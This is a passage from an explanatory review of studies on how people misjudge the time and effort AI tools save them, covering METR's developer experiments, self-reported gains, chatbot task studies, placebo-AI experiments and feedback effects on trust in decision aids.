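5. After the last task, the developer estimated how much AI had changed the time the work took.

The researchers measured the effect as a percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative *S* is a saving. The raw averages gave an increase of 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated increase to 19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%.

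| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured | +19% |

The confidence interval almost reaches zero, so the experiment is only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but it is much stronger evidence that they misjudged its effect. Even if the true change was only +2%, their estimate of −20% was wrong by 22 percentage points. The experts were less accurate than the developers, although METR had described the study and projects to them in detail and offered more money for more accurate forecasts.

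The developers were wrong about how AI would affect the time tasks took, but they were much better at predicting which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

The developers' estimate after the study is more surprising than their forecast, because by then they had done tasks with and without AI and reported the times themselves. But even a developer who carefully compared their own times could not have told whether AI helped, because each had only about 15 tasks, one-sixteenth of the total. A confidence interval from that many tasks would be roughly four times as wide as METR's on the logarithmic scale the researchers used, running from about 36% less time with AI to 121% more.

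The developers' average estimate after the study was almost the same as their forecast before it. Noise alone doesn't explain this error, because if they had simply been unsure, some would have guessed too high and others too low, and the average would have been near the measured value.

Overestimating AI may also have caused some of the slowdown, since developers who knew that it would slow a task down could have chosen to work without it. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism as one of five likely causes, along with the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size of the projects, the unreliability of the AI's code, and its lack of information about unwritten conventions. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In the labelled screen recordings, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts,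 checking the results, waiting or doing nothing visible.

Some developers said that working with AI took less effort. If they were willing to take longer in exchange for easier work, it was reasonable to use AI, but they were still wrong to believe that it saved time.

### Newer tools and missing tasks

The slowdown occurred when experts used early-2025 tools on code they knew very well. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero.

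Some later texts misreport these figures, perhaps because METR writes "a speedup of −18%" to mean 18% less time. The estimate for the original group went from 19% more time to 18% less, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes it as "essentially unchanged".

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low, because the experiment needs people who will do half their tasks without AI. By late 2025, more developers were refusing to take part on those terms. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people.

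An experiment can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 14.5, a saving of 27.5%. If the developer leaves those three tasks out of the experiment, it will show a saving of only 5%.

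This argument assumes that developers can tell where AI helps most, which is not obvious after the first experiment. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analyzed the new data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Their forecasts therefore seem to partly predict where AI helps. The analysis can't cover tasks that nobody submitted, so the size of the missing savings remains unknown.

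Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and then had trouble saying how long the agent's task had taken them. If they counted the waiting time, they would overstate how long they had worked on the task.

Data from companies also suggest that the slowdown found earlier no longer holds. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity more than they raised the firms' output. With agents, code reviews took longer and reviewers asked for changes more often. A programmer who correctly estimates how much time she saves may therefore overestimate how much her firm saves,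 because some of the extra work falls on colleagues.

METR's more recent *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which nobody had to work without AI. All participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, participants couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best. However, the result only compares the two models and doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

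### Self-reported gains

Surveying people about how much AI helps them costs much less than running an experiment, and participants don't have to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which is equivalent to spending 67% less time per task. The saving in the late-2025 experiment was 18%, equivalent to working about 1.2 times as fast.

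The two figures are not directly comparable, because the survey came later and covered other kinds of work. People also choose different tasks when they have AI. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes up a tenth of the week and AI makes no difference to the rest, the academic's speed gain is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

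The academic can truthfully report doing the week's tasks 3.9 times as fast with AI. But the academic would not have made the website without AI, and not having it might have made little difference.

METR therefore also asked, in three ways, how much more valuable people's work had become. One question was how many months it would have taken, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents gave noticeably different answers to two questions that METR had meant to be nearly equivalent, so the wording affects the result.

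Respondents also put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 figure is close to what the developers in METR's first experiment believed at the time (20% less time, or working 1.25 times as fast) and far from what METR measured. The comparison is loose, since most respondents were not maintaining large open-source projects, but it suggests that people's view of the early tools hasn't become much less favourable in hindsight.

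METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR offers four possible reasons. The staff may have corrected their estimates because they know how far off the developers in the first experiment were, or they may have overcorrected. Their work may suit AI less well, or they may be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps a lot. METR leans weakly towards the first reason. The survey can't show which is right, because nobody measured how much AI actually helped the staff or the other respondents.

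METR came closest to checking these answers when it reviewed the seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could see published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two other answers looked doubtful, and two contained too little information to judge. The seventh person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this had increased the quantity of output more than its value. Extreme answers are the most likely to be exaggerated, so these seven are weak evidence about the median answer.

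The sample may also over-represent AI enthusiasts, or at least people with strong opinions about AI. METR recruited respondents through the code-sharing site GitHub, academic directories, its own contacts and the social network X, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR thinks average gains as large as those reported are possible, but suspects that respondents would give lower figures if they thought about the questions for longer.

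AI companies use surveys like this to judge how much their models speed up their own research. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because METR had earlier found that people have trouble giving calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also questions a fourfold gain from one of the company's models. It suggests that informed employees who had thought about it in some detail would estimate a speedup closer to 1.5 times.

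One alternative is to infer the gain from output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, applies standard economic models, and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher achieves. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about the code is a strong one, because in METR's first experiment, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work than those without, yet took longer to finish.

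### Errands for a chatbot

People also ask chatbots to do tasks that take a minute or two by hand. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 2,691 participants, of what people expect to gain from this. The 24 tasks had easy and harder versions, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five, adding two numbers or seven, and writing a one-sentence or five-sentence product review. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o.

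In the second study, 600 people predicted how much time and effort tasks would take them alone and with help. Some were asked about help from AI and others about help from another person. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, randomly assigned either to work alone or to send the chatbot at least one message. A hidden timer recorded how long they took. Afterwards they rated their effort on a seven-point scale that combined questions about mental demand, hurry, frustration and other factors.

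| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| Time with AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
| Time saved | 55.7 s | 7.5 s |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People expected to save more than seven times as much time as the chatbot actually saved, and the actual saving was small enough to be due to chance. The overestimate has two parts, one for each of the times that people had to predict:

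overestimate = (predicted time alone − actual time alone) + (actual time with AI − predicted time with AI)

= (99.0 − 93.7) + (86.2 − 43.3) = 5.3 + 42.9 = 48.2 seconds

Nearly 90% of the error thus came from predicting the time with AI. People predicted quite well how long they would take alone. They had to guess both times before starting the job, whereas the programmer who has finished a job with AI knows how long it took and has to guess only how long she would have taken alone.

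People may have forgotten to count their own part of the work. Participants with the chatbot spent 48.7 seconds on the prompt alone, longer than the 43.3 seconds others had predicted for the whole task. They spent another 37.6 seconds on the reply. On the easy tasks, they took 70.2 seconds, compared with 60.2 for people working alone.

The average saving was small, but the effect varied widely between tasks. The chatbot saved about 89 seconds on the five-sentence review and 81 seconds on editing a longer text, but it added about 35 seconds to naming the colour that white and black make. It made six tasks clearly faster and five clearly slower. Someone who used it only where it helped would save a good deal of time, so knowing which tasks to use it for is more useful than knowing the average saving.

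Yu and colleagues describe the error as specific to AI, because people expected human help to save much less time. Participants predicted that help from another, highly intelligent participant would reduce task time only from 94 to 83.2 seconds. But the researchers did not measure how long tasks take with such help, so the comparison does not show that people misjudge AI's help more than a person's.

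The pattern was reversed for effort. People predicted almost exactly how little effort the tasks would take with AI, but they expected working alone to be harder than it was. So they overestimated the saving by 0.28 points, though more than two-thirds of the expected saving was real. The chatbot reduced effort on 17 of the 24 tasks.

This makes it harder to call people's use of the chatbot inefficient, as Yu and colleagues do. They point to the first study, in which 498 people chose whether to use it. Those who used it saved no time and reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99). But people may have used the chatbot when they found a task difficult, which would raise users' reported effort even if the chatbot helped them. The second study is a better test because it assigned people at random. In that study, people with the chatbot took as long as those working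 alone but got the same work done with less effort.

### How often people use it

Yu and colleagues also report that people underestimate how often they will use AI. People in the second study's prediction sample said they would prefer to use it for 33% of tasks, but participants in the first study used it for 47%. The gap was wider for easy tasks (20% versus 38%) than for harder ones (46% versus 57%). Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of those who got that task did.

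These figures are weaker evidence of misjudgement than the predicted times. The question was how people would *prefer* to do a task, and someone can prefer to work alone but still expect to end up using the chatbot. The people who stated a preference had no chatbot in front of them, while those who did the tasks had one just below the answer box. One participant said, "I used AI because it was there." A single message counted as use, even if the participant sent it out of curiosity or to check an answer. The results do show that stated preferences poorly predict how much people will use a chatbot that is easy to access.

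### After two tasks with AI

In the third study, practice with AI led people to use it more often afterwards. The 592 participants first did two tasks with AI, did two tasks alone, or filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Starting alone made no clear difference compared with the questionnaire, so the gap came from the people who had used AI.

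At the end, participants rated their agreement that the tasks were faster to do without AI. Easy tasks were faster without AI on average, and most participants agreed to some extent. Those who had started with AI agreed less, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale, so using the chatbot had made their opinion less accurate. It had no clear effect on their views about effort.

The shift is small, and the choice participants had just made may explain part of it. They gave the rating last, so someone who had used the chatbot for an easy task had a reason to say it was quick. The researchers could test for this by asking for the rating before offering the choice. They could also ask for an estimate in seconds and compare it with the timer.

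All three studies used tasks that take less than five minutes and a chat window into which people had to type or paste each request. The figures in seconds do not apply to day-long jobs, where writing the prompt is a much smaller share of the total time, or to agents that already have the files and need less explanation. The predicted and actual times also came mostly from different people, with only 307 in both groups. The averages can show that people overestimate the savings as a group, but not whether those who predict the largest savings are the most wrong. People who said they get less enjoyment from thinking did, however, predict larger savings. The third study hid the timer, so participants practiced with the chatbot without learning how long they took.

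## Why do these judgements err, and do experience and feedback correct them?

Yu and colleagues found that using a chatbot for two tasks made people's opinion of its speed less accurate, so practice does not automatically correct these judgements. Whether anything else corrects them depends partly on why people misjudge an aid. There are six main explanations, which predict different errors.

| Explanation | Effect on forecasts | Effect on self-estimates | What else should be true |
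|---|---|---|---|
| People already believe that AI helps | Too high | Too high, if the belief survives use | People expect a gain even from an aid that does nothing |
| People mistake fluent output for correct output | Too high, but only after earlier use | Too high | Estimates rise during use |
| People credit themselves with the aid's work | None on forecasts of the aid | Too high for their own skill | Estimates of unaided ability rise during use |
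| People engage too little to notice errors | None | Too high | People tell right answers from wrong ones less well with an aid than alone |
| People never learn the outcome | Errors persist | Errors persist | Feedback makes estimates more accurate |
| Statistical artefacts, such as ceilings and regression to the mean | Too high for poor results, too low for good ones | The same | The pattern appears with and without an aid |

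Several of these explanations could be true at once. Unlike the others, lack of feedback explains why an error lasts but not why it is an overestimate.

### Expecting help from an aid that does nothing

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) used a placebo to separate the effect of believing that a system helps from the effect of actual help. Participants had 45 seconds to unscramble each word. The researchers told some of them that an adaptive system would adjust the difficulty to suit them, but there was no such system, and everyone in a given experiment worked under the same conditions.

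The first experiment, with 255 people in the analysis, had three groups. The first expected no adaptation. The second heard that the system would pick an easier puzzle after errors and a harder one after right answers. The third heard that an AI would use the webcam to judge their stress from their heart rate and facial expressions. The second group predicted better performance than the first group did, and also rated their performance higher afterwards. The third group's ratings did not clearly differ from the first group's. All three groups solved about the same share of puzzles (70.6%, 71.1% and 67.6%).

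People in the second group could have noticed the deception, because an easier puzzle should have followed each error and often didn't. Yet they agreed more than the first group that the puzzles had adapted well (4.30 against 3.54 on a seven-point scale). In a random order, an easy puzzle will sometimes follow an error by chance. Kosch and colleagues suggest that people gave these apparent confirmations more weight than the cases that did not fit.

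In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, and half of the people started with the AI. Before each set, participants estimated how many puzzles they would solve.

| | Expected, out of 40 | Solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| With the sham AI | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| Without it | 21.1 | 24.3 |
| Difference | 3.3 | 0.2 |

On average, people forecast their results with the sham AI almost perfectly, but they underestimated what they could do alone, so they expected a gain that did not exist. A researcher who had asked only about results with AI would have concluded that they were well calibrated. Belief in AI can therefore distort people's estimates of how much it helps them without making them overconfident about their results with it.

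Doing the puzzles lowered people's ratings of their performance by more than a point on the seven-point scale, both with the sham AI and without it, but the gap between the two ratings remained. Participants could notice that the puzzles were harder than they had thought, but they had no direct way to see that the AI contributed nothing.

Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected a larger gain from the AI did somewhat better with it (a correlation of 0.28). They take this as partial support for the idea that belief affects performance. But practice could produce the same correlation. Participants estimated their second score after finishing the first set, so someone who was getting better at the puzzles could both expect to solve more of the second set and do so. This would make the AI look better for people who used it second and worse for people who used it first.

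Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, used a more elaborate sham. Participants wore a cap that recorded their brain activity. The researchers told them that an AI would use these signals to tune inaudible sounds that improved their thinking, but no sound played. Participants then played a card game in which they saw 27 cards face up for a second, watched them being shuffled, and turned over as many as they dared while trying to avoid losing cards. The sounds were supposed to help them follow the cards, which moved too fast for anyone to follow.

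The analysis covered 27 people. Before playing, they expected an average of 480 points with the sham system on and 347 with it off. After the debriefing, only one said they had not believed in the system, although eleven others reported some suspicion. The experiment could not show whether belief improved performance, because the researchers had fixed in advance which rounds would end in a loss. Switching the system on had no clear effect on the average number of cards people turned over, but those who expected more from it took more risks when they thought it was on.

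Villa and colleagues conclude that participants still believed the system helped them after they had played the game. When asked whether they did better with the system, participants gave an average of 4.81 on a seven-point scale before playing and 4.44 afterwards, a drop that could be due to chance. But the researchers compared both averages with 3 as the neutral answer, when the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. The later average is only about 1.4 standard errors above 4. Participants' average agreement that the system had improved their performance was 4.11. They clearly expected a benefit, but there is only weak evidence that they still believed in it after playing.

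Some sham treatments do change performance. In *Evidence for Cognitive Placebo and Nocebo Effects in Healthy Individuals*, Turi, Bjørkedal and colleagues (2018) gave 80 people sham brain stimulation and used suggestion and conditioning to make them expect a better or worse result. This affected how they learned from rewards. A review, *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement*, describes mixed results. In one study, students scored higher on a knowledge test when they believed that the answers were being flashed too briefly to see. In another, people who expected a tone to help or hinder them judged their performance accordingly, but their actual performance did not change. When belief improves performance, part of the expected gain is real even though the aid itself does nothing.

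These experiments show that a description can be enough to make people expect a gain. They are weaker evidence that people already held an unjustified belief, because a researcher had just told participants that the system would help, and it was reasonable to believe that. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence of a prior belief in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*. They found that people still expected to do better with a sham AI after reading that it made users perform worse. They also measured small real gains in speed and accuracy.

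### What changes during use

Prior belief explains the forecasts well, including those of METR's developers, who expected AI to save time and still believed that it had after finishing their tasks. It explains rising estimates less well. In the first LSAT experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, participants' estimates of their own score rose during the test, and their estimates of ChatGPT's score rose by more than twice as much. If participants had only held on to their initial beliefs, experience should have left their estimates unchanged or brought them closer to the truth, so something they saw or felt while using ChatGPT must have impressed them.

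Fluent text is a likely cause of these errors. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a proposed mechanism in which people check their work when it feels difficult, and a smooth, instant answer removes that warning. The most direct support comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who found that longer explanations raised confidence without being more accurate. If this confidence came only from a general belief in AI, it should not depend on the length of an explanation.

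People's confidence in their own judgements can also follow the confidence that an AI expresses. Koch summarises a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues that found this effect. It persisted after the AI was no longer present, and immediate feedback only partly reduced it.

Fluency cannot be the whole explanation, since people expected to gain from the sham systems even though these produced no text. It also explains little about estimates of time, because polish may make an answer look correct without making the work seem faster. People may instead judge time by effort, and assume that work that felt easier was also quicker. METR's developers and the people who ran errands with a chatbot did report less effort. The third study by Yu and colleagues fits this explanation less well, because using the chatbot changed people's opinions about time without clearly changing their opinions about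 effort.

Research on memory gives some support to the idea that people credit themselves with the aid's work. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports an experiment in which people produced ideas and written elaborations, with or without AI, and later had to say whether each had come from them or the AI. They were right less often when AI had been involved. If AI had supplied only the idea, the odds of correctly remembering who wrote the elaboration fell by 65%. People also overestimated how accurate these memories were, by 12% for ideas and 6% for elaborations. But someone who forgets where an idea came from may just as well credit their own idea to the AI.

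Misplaced credit also doesn't explain well why people overestimate a joint result. If the bookkeeper from the first section gets 13 invoices right with the model's help and believes that she did all the work herself, she is wrong about her skill but can still be right about the 13. Misplaced credit should raise people's estimates of what they could do alone. Fernandes and colleagues asked for these estimates before and after the LSAT questions, and the average hardly moved. People in two studies also made the opposite mistake of giving the aid too much credit. Fernandes and colleagues' participants thought that ChatGPT had helped them more than it probably had, and METR's developers thought that AI had saved them time when it had probably slowed them down.

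Low engagement seems a more promising explanation, because many people in the LSAT experiments pasted in the question and accepted the reply. People who don't work through a problem have little chance to notice a mistake in the answer. Koch's review also includes a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues. Those who trusted AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported putting in more.

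Still, in the second LSAT experiment, people who worked alone were no better than people with ChatGPT at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, even though they had to think about every question. This suggests that low engagement is not the main cause. More effort would probably help most where errors are easy to see once someone looks, as with a wrong sum or a missing file, and less where a careful reader can still be fooled. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested alternative ways for students to work with a language model and found that effort, confidence and learning did not rise and fall together. Getting people to work harder may therefore not be enough to make them judge their own performance better.

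### Can artefacts explain the errors?

Statistical artefacts can explain some patterns in the data without any false belief about AI. In the LSAT experiments, the lowest scorers may have overestimated most because of ceilings and luck, which also complicate the Dunning-Kruger effect. The effect of luck, known as regression to the mean, arises from sorting people by score. Sorting does not change the average error of the whole group, so regression to the mean cannot explain why the group as a whole overestimated.

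If people have little idea how they did and guess near the middle of the scale, around 10 out of 20, a group that does badly will overestimate its score and a group that does well will underestimate it. The participants with ChatGPT got about 13 right, so guessing near the middle should have made their estimates too low. They guessed 16.5, so the overestimate in these results needs another explanation.

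### Feedback after every decision

Most people in these studies never learned how well they had done. If that is why the errors persist, feedback should help. Research on unaided decisions only partly supports this, according to Wiczorek and Meyer's *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019). Performance feedback reduced overconfidence in some experiments and made no difference in others. Stone and Opel found that feedback on how well people had judged reduced their overconfidence, but feedback that taught them more about the task increased it.

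Wiczorek and Meyer tested feedback on aided work with 80 students, who acted as quality inspectors. Each product was shown as a set of vertical bars, whose average length differed between faulty and intact products. The lengths overlapped between the two kinds, so nobody could judge every product correctly. Participants gained ten points for a right decision and lost ten for a wrong one, and more points improved their chances in a cash lottery.

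The researchers measured how well people and aids separated faulty products from intact ones with an index from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty products that the inspector rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact products that the inspector rejects. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so *d′* is 0 for someone who guesses and rises as faulty and intact products become easier to tell apart. Half of the products were faulty, and for an inspector who favours neither answer, the share of correct decisions is Φ(d′/2).

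Working alone, participants first practised on 60 products and then did another 60. They then practised with an aid on 80 products before doing 200 more with it. Half had an aid that was better than they were, and half had one that was worse. Everyone learned after each practice decision whether it was right, but only half continued to get this feedback afterwards.

| | d′ | Approximate share right | Confidence in decisions (1–5) | Trust in the aid (1–5) |
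|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1.79 | 81% | 3.48 | – |
| Better aid alone | 2.60 | 90% | – | 3.35 after practice |
| Person with better aid, no feedback | 2.00 | 84% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Person with better aid, feedback | 2.48 | 89% | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Weaker aid alone | 1.05 | 70% | – | 2.53 after practice |
| Person with weaker aid, no feedback | 1.60 | 79% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Person with weaker aid, feedback | 1.61 | 79% | 3.3 | 2.1 |

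After practice, people rated their trust in the better aid about as high as their confidence in their own decisions, although the aid made roughly half as many errors. Wiczorek and Meyer call this a miscalibration that could come from overconfidence, too little trust or both. People answered different questions for the two ratings, so similar scores don't prove they thought the aid was only as good as they were. But their behaviour suggests they undervalued it. Without further feedback, they did not do significantly better with the aid than alone, although they could have reached 90% by always following it.

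Feedback brought them close to that level. They followed the better aid more, and their joint *d′* rose from 2.00 to 2.48. People with feedback were also more confident in their decisions than people without it, although the researchers had thought feedback might help by making them humbler. With the better aid, they had good reason to be more confident, since their decisions had improved. They seem to have learned to use the aid better without rating it as more trustworthy. The paper's abstract reports an increase in trust, but the ratings show no significant effect.

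With the weaker aid, feedback made no difference to performance, and people did worse than they had alone. To discover this from the feedback, they needed to know how often they would have been right without the aid. But the aid's advice appeared one second after each picture, and the feedback concerned only the final decision. If participants had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, the researchers could have shown them the results of both that answer and the final decision, which would have given them feedback on uplift as well as on joint performance.

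These results also count against the idea that people weigh trust against self-confidence when they decide whether to rely on an aid. Participants trusted the weaker aid much less than themselves and still followed it to some extent. Their confidence in their own decisions did not predict how much they relied on an aid. Their trust in the aid did, with a correlation of 0.31, but this figure appears to combine both groups, so it may only reflect that participants trusted and used the better aid more. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the aid as a team member and feel they should take some of its advice and contribute something themselves, regardless of how well each performs.

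### An aid that gets better or worse

In that experiment, each aid's performance stayed constant. Real systems change, and an update can change a language model overnight. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, had 80 people judge whether a picture contained more orange or more blue pixels, when the true split was 51 to 49. An aid recommended an answer, and participants learned the right one after every picture.

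Over six blocks of 50 pictures, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Because there were only two possible answers, an aid that was right half the time was no better than guessing. Every ten pictures, participants rated how much they could trust the aid and how confident they were in their own abilities.

Neither trust nor self-confidence followed the aid's reliability. The group that started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even at the end, when its advice was worthless. The group that started with the worthless aid did not come to trust it more as it became perfect. Self-confidence stayed about the same in both groups. Early experience apparently set the level of trust, and 300 rounds of feedback did not change it much.

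Participants got more answers right when the aid was more reliable, but that does not mean they noticed the change, because someone who follows an aid on a fixed share of pictures will do better whenever the aid improves. Accuracy depended more strongly on reliability in the group whose aid became less reliable, which suggests that these people relied on it more and kept doing so for too long.

Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback may have stabilised trust, because trust had fallen over time in both groups in earlier experiments without feedback. Everyone in the new experiment received feedback, so it cannot confirm this. The participants also worked online and had to move the same two sliders 30 times, so some may have stopped thinking about them, which could hide a real change in opinion. In the pasteurisation experiments, trust fell after a fault and then recovered, perhaps because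 a broken pump is easier to notice than a gradual drop from 90% to 80%.

### Judging one's own skill after practice with AI

People can also get feedback on how they use an aid rather than on how well they perform. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of feedback in *Designing Against Deskilling* with 704 adults who practised sums with fractions. Some could ask a language model for hints, intermediate results or the complete answer. After ten practice problems, everyone predicted how many of six new problems they would solve without help, then tried to solve them.

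One of the five groups practised without AI, and another practised with it. A third also received a short note after each problem about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next. The researchers call these notes metacognitive feedback because they are meant to help people monitor their own thinking. A fourth group earned fewer points for a right answer if they had asked for more help, and a fifth had both the notes and this scoring rule.

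The notes roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51). The evidence for both effects is moderate. People who received notes did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI.

The notes did not clearly change how accurately people predicted their scores:

| Group | Average score, out of 6 | Underestimate |
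|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.9 | 0.93 |
| AI only | 3.7 | 0.53 |
| AI with notes | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| AI with points | 3.5 | 0.68 |
| AI with notes and points | 3.8 | 0.55 |

Every group's predictions were too low, and the differences between the groups' errors could be due to chance (p = 0.219). The groups also did not differ clearly in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This is not surprising, because the notes contained no information about results. Maier and colleagues had told the model that wrote them never to say whether an answer was right.

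The learners underestimated their performance, whereas participants in the LSAT experiments overestimated theirs. The difficulty of the questions does not explain the difference. The learners solved 63% of the fraction problems and guessed about 11 percentage points too low, while participants with ChatGPT in the first LSAT experiment answered 65% of the questions correctly and guessed about 18 points too high.

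The learners predicted what they could do by themselves, whereas the LSAT participants judged answers that mostly came from a chatbot they overrated. The quality of the assistant's answers should therefore have mattered less to the learners' predictions. The learners had also seen the correct solution to every practice problem, with or without AI, which gave them a record of successes and failures that none of the LSAT participants had. Because all the learners saw the solutions, the experiment cannot show how much this feedback contributed.

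Artefacts may also explain part of the underestimate. The average prediction was about 3.1 out of six, close to what people would predict if they were unsure and guessed half. Also, 303 of the 704 learners got everything right or everything wrong. Given the average score, most of these probably had full marks, so they could not have overestimated their score. The result is therefore better evidence that overestimation is not universal than that people tend to underestimate their arithmetic.

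People can also miss a loss of skill after practising with AI. Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 (discussed in Koch and in Maier and colleagues). Students with unrestricted access to the model did 48% better during practice but 17% worse than other students in a later exam without it, and they did not recognise the decline. The results they had seen with the model were a poor guide to how they would do alone. To separate the effect of the aid from the effect of feedback, a study could ask each learner to predict both their aided and unaided scores, and show solutions to only half of the learners.

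## What should knowing about faults in advance change?

Operators get feedback only after they have made their decisions, if at all. A manufacturer, trainer or colleague can also tell them about an aid's faults before they start, either as a rate ("it gets one invoice in five wrong") or as a description ("it gets foreign invoices wrong"). Some of the operators' judgements should then change a great deal, while others should hardly change even if everyone believes the information.

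### Expected and surprising faults

According to Lee and See, a fault's effect on trust depends as much on its predictability as on its size. They cite experiments by Muir and Moray and by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh, in which a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error. They also cite Riley's 1994 finding that people rely on faulty automation if they already know about the fault.

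One reason is that operators can allow for a fault they know about. But even when they can't work around a fault, it should reduce their trust less if they expected it, because they learn nothing new about the aid from it. Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs from evidence, quantifies this.

A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution can represent an operator's belief about an aid's reliability. This is roughly what someone would believe after seeing *a* right outputs and *b* faults, and the best estimate of reliability is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each new right output adds 1 to *a*, and each fault adds 1 to *b*. For example, two operators might use an aid that is right 80% of the time. One knows this, while the other has heard nothing and assumes that the aid is nearly perfect. Both then see eight right outputs and two faults.

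| | Uninformed operator | Informed operator |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | Beta(19, 1) | Beta(16, 4) |
| Estimate at the start | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Belief after ten cases | Beta(27, 3) | Beta(24, 6) |
| Estimate after ten cases | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The faults lower the uninformed operator's estimate by five points and leave the informed operator's unchanged. But the uninformed operator's estimate is still higher, and it is ten points too high. The theory therefore predicts that informed operators will lose less trust, not that they will end up with more. Researchers who measure trust only at the end may find that the informed group trusts the aid less, and wrongly conclude that the information did harm. The difference also shrinks slowly. After both operators see the same *n* cases, their estimates differ by 3/(20 + *n*), so it takes 280 cases to bring them within one point.

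Informed operators could end up with more trust if a fault makes uninformed operators suspect that the aid is broken. This is the all-or-none thinking that some researchers attribute to a perfect automation schema. Suppose that both operators are at first 90% sure that the aid is in working order, and that a broken aid would be right only half the time. The uninformed operator thinks a working aid is right 95% of the time, and the informed operator knows that the figure is 80%. Bayes' rule then gives these estimates of the aid's reliability:

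| | At the start | After one fault | After two faults in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed operator | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Informed operator | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

A single fault now gives the informed operator an advantage over the uninformed one. The uninformed operator's estimate would recover to 0.92 if the next eight outputs were right, but the operator may switch the aid off before then. Advance knowledge should therefore matter most when faults come early.

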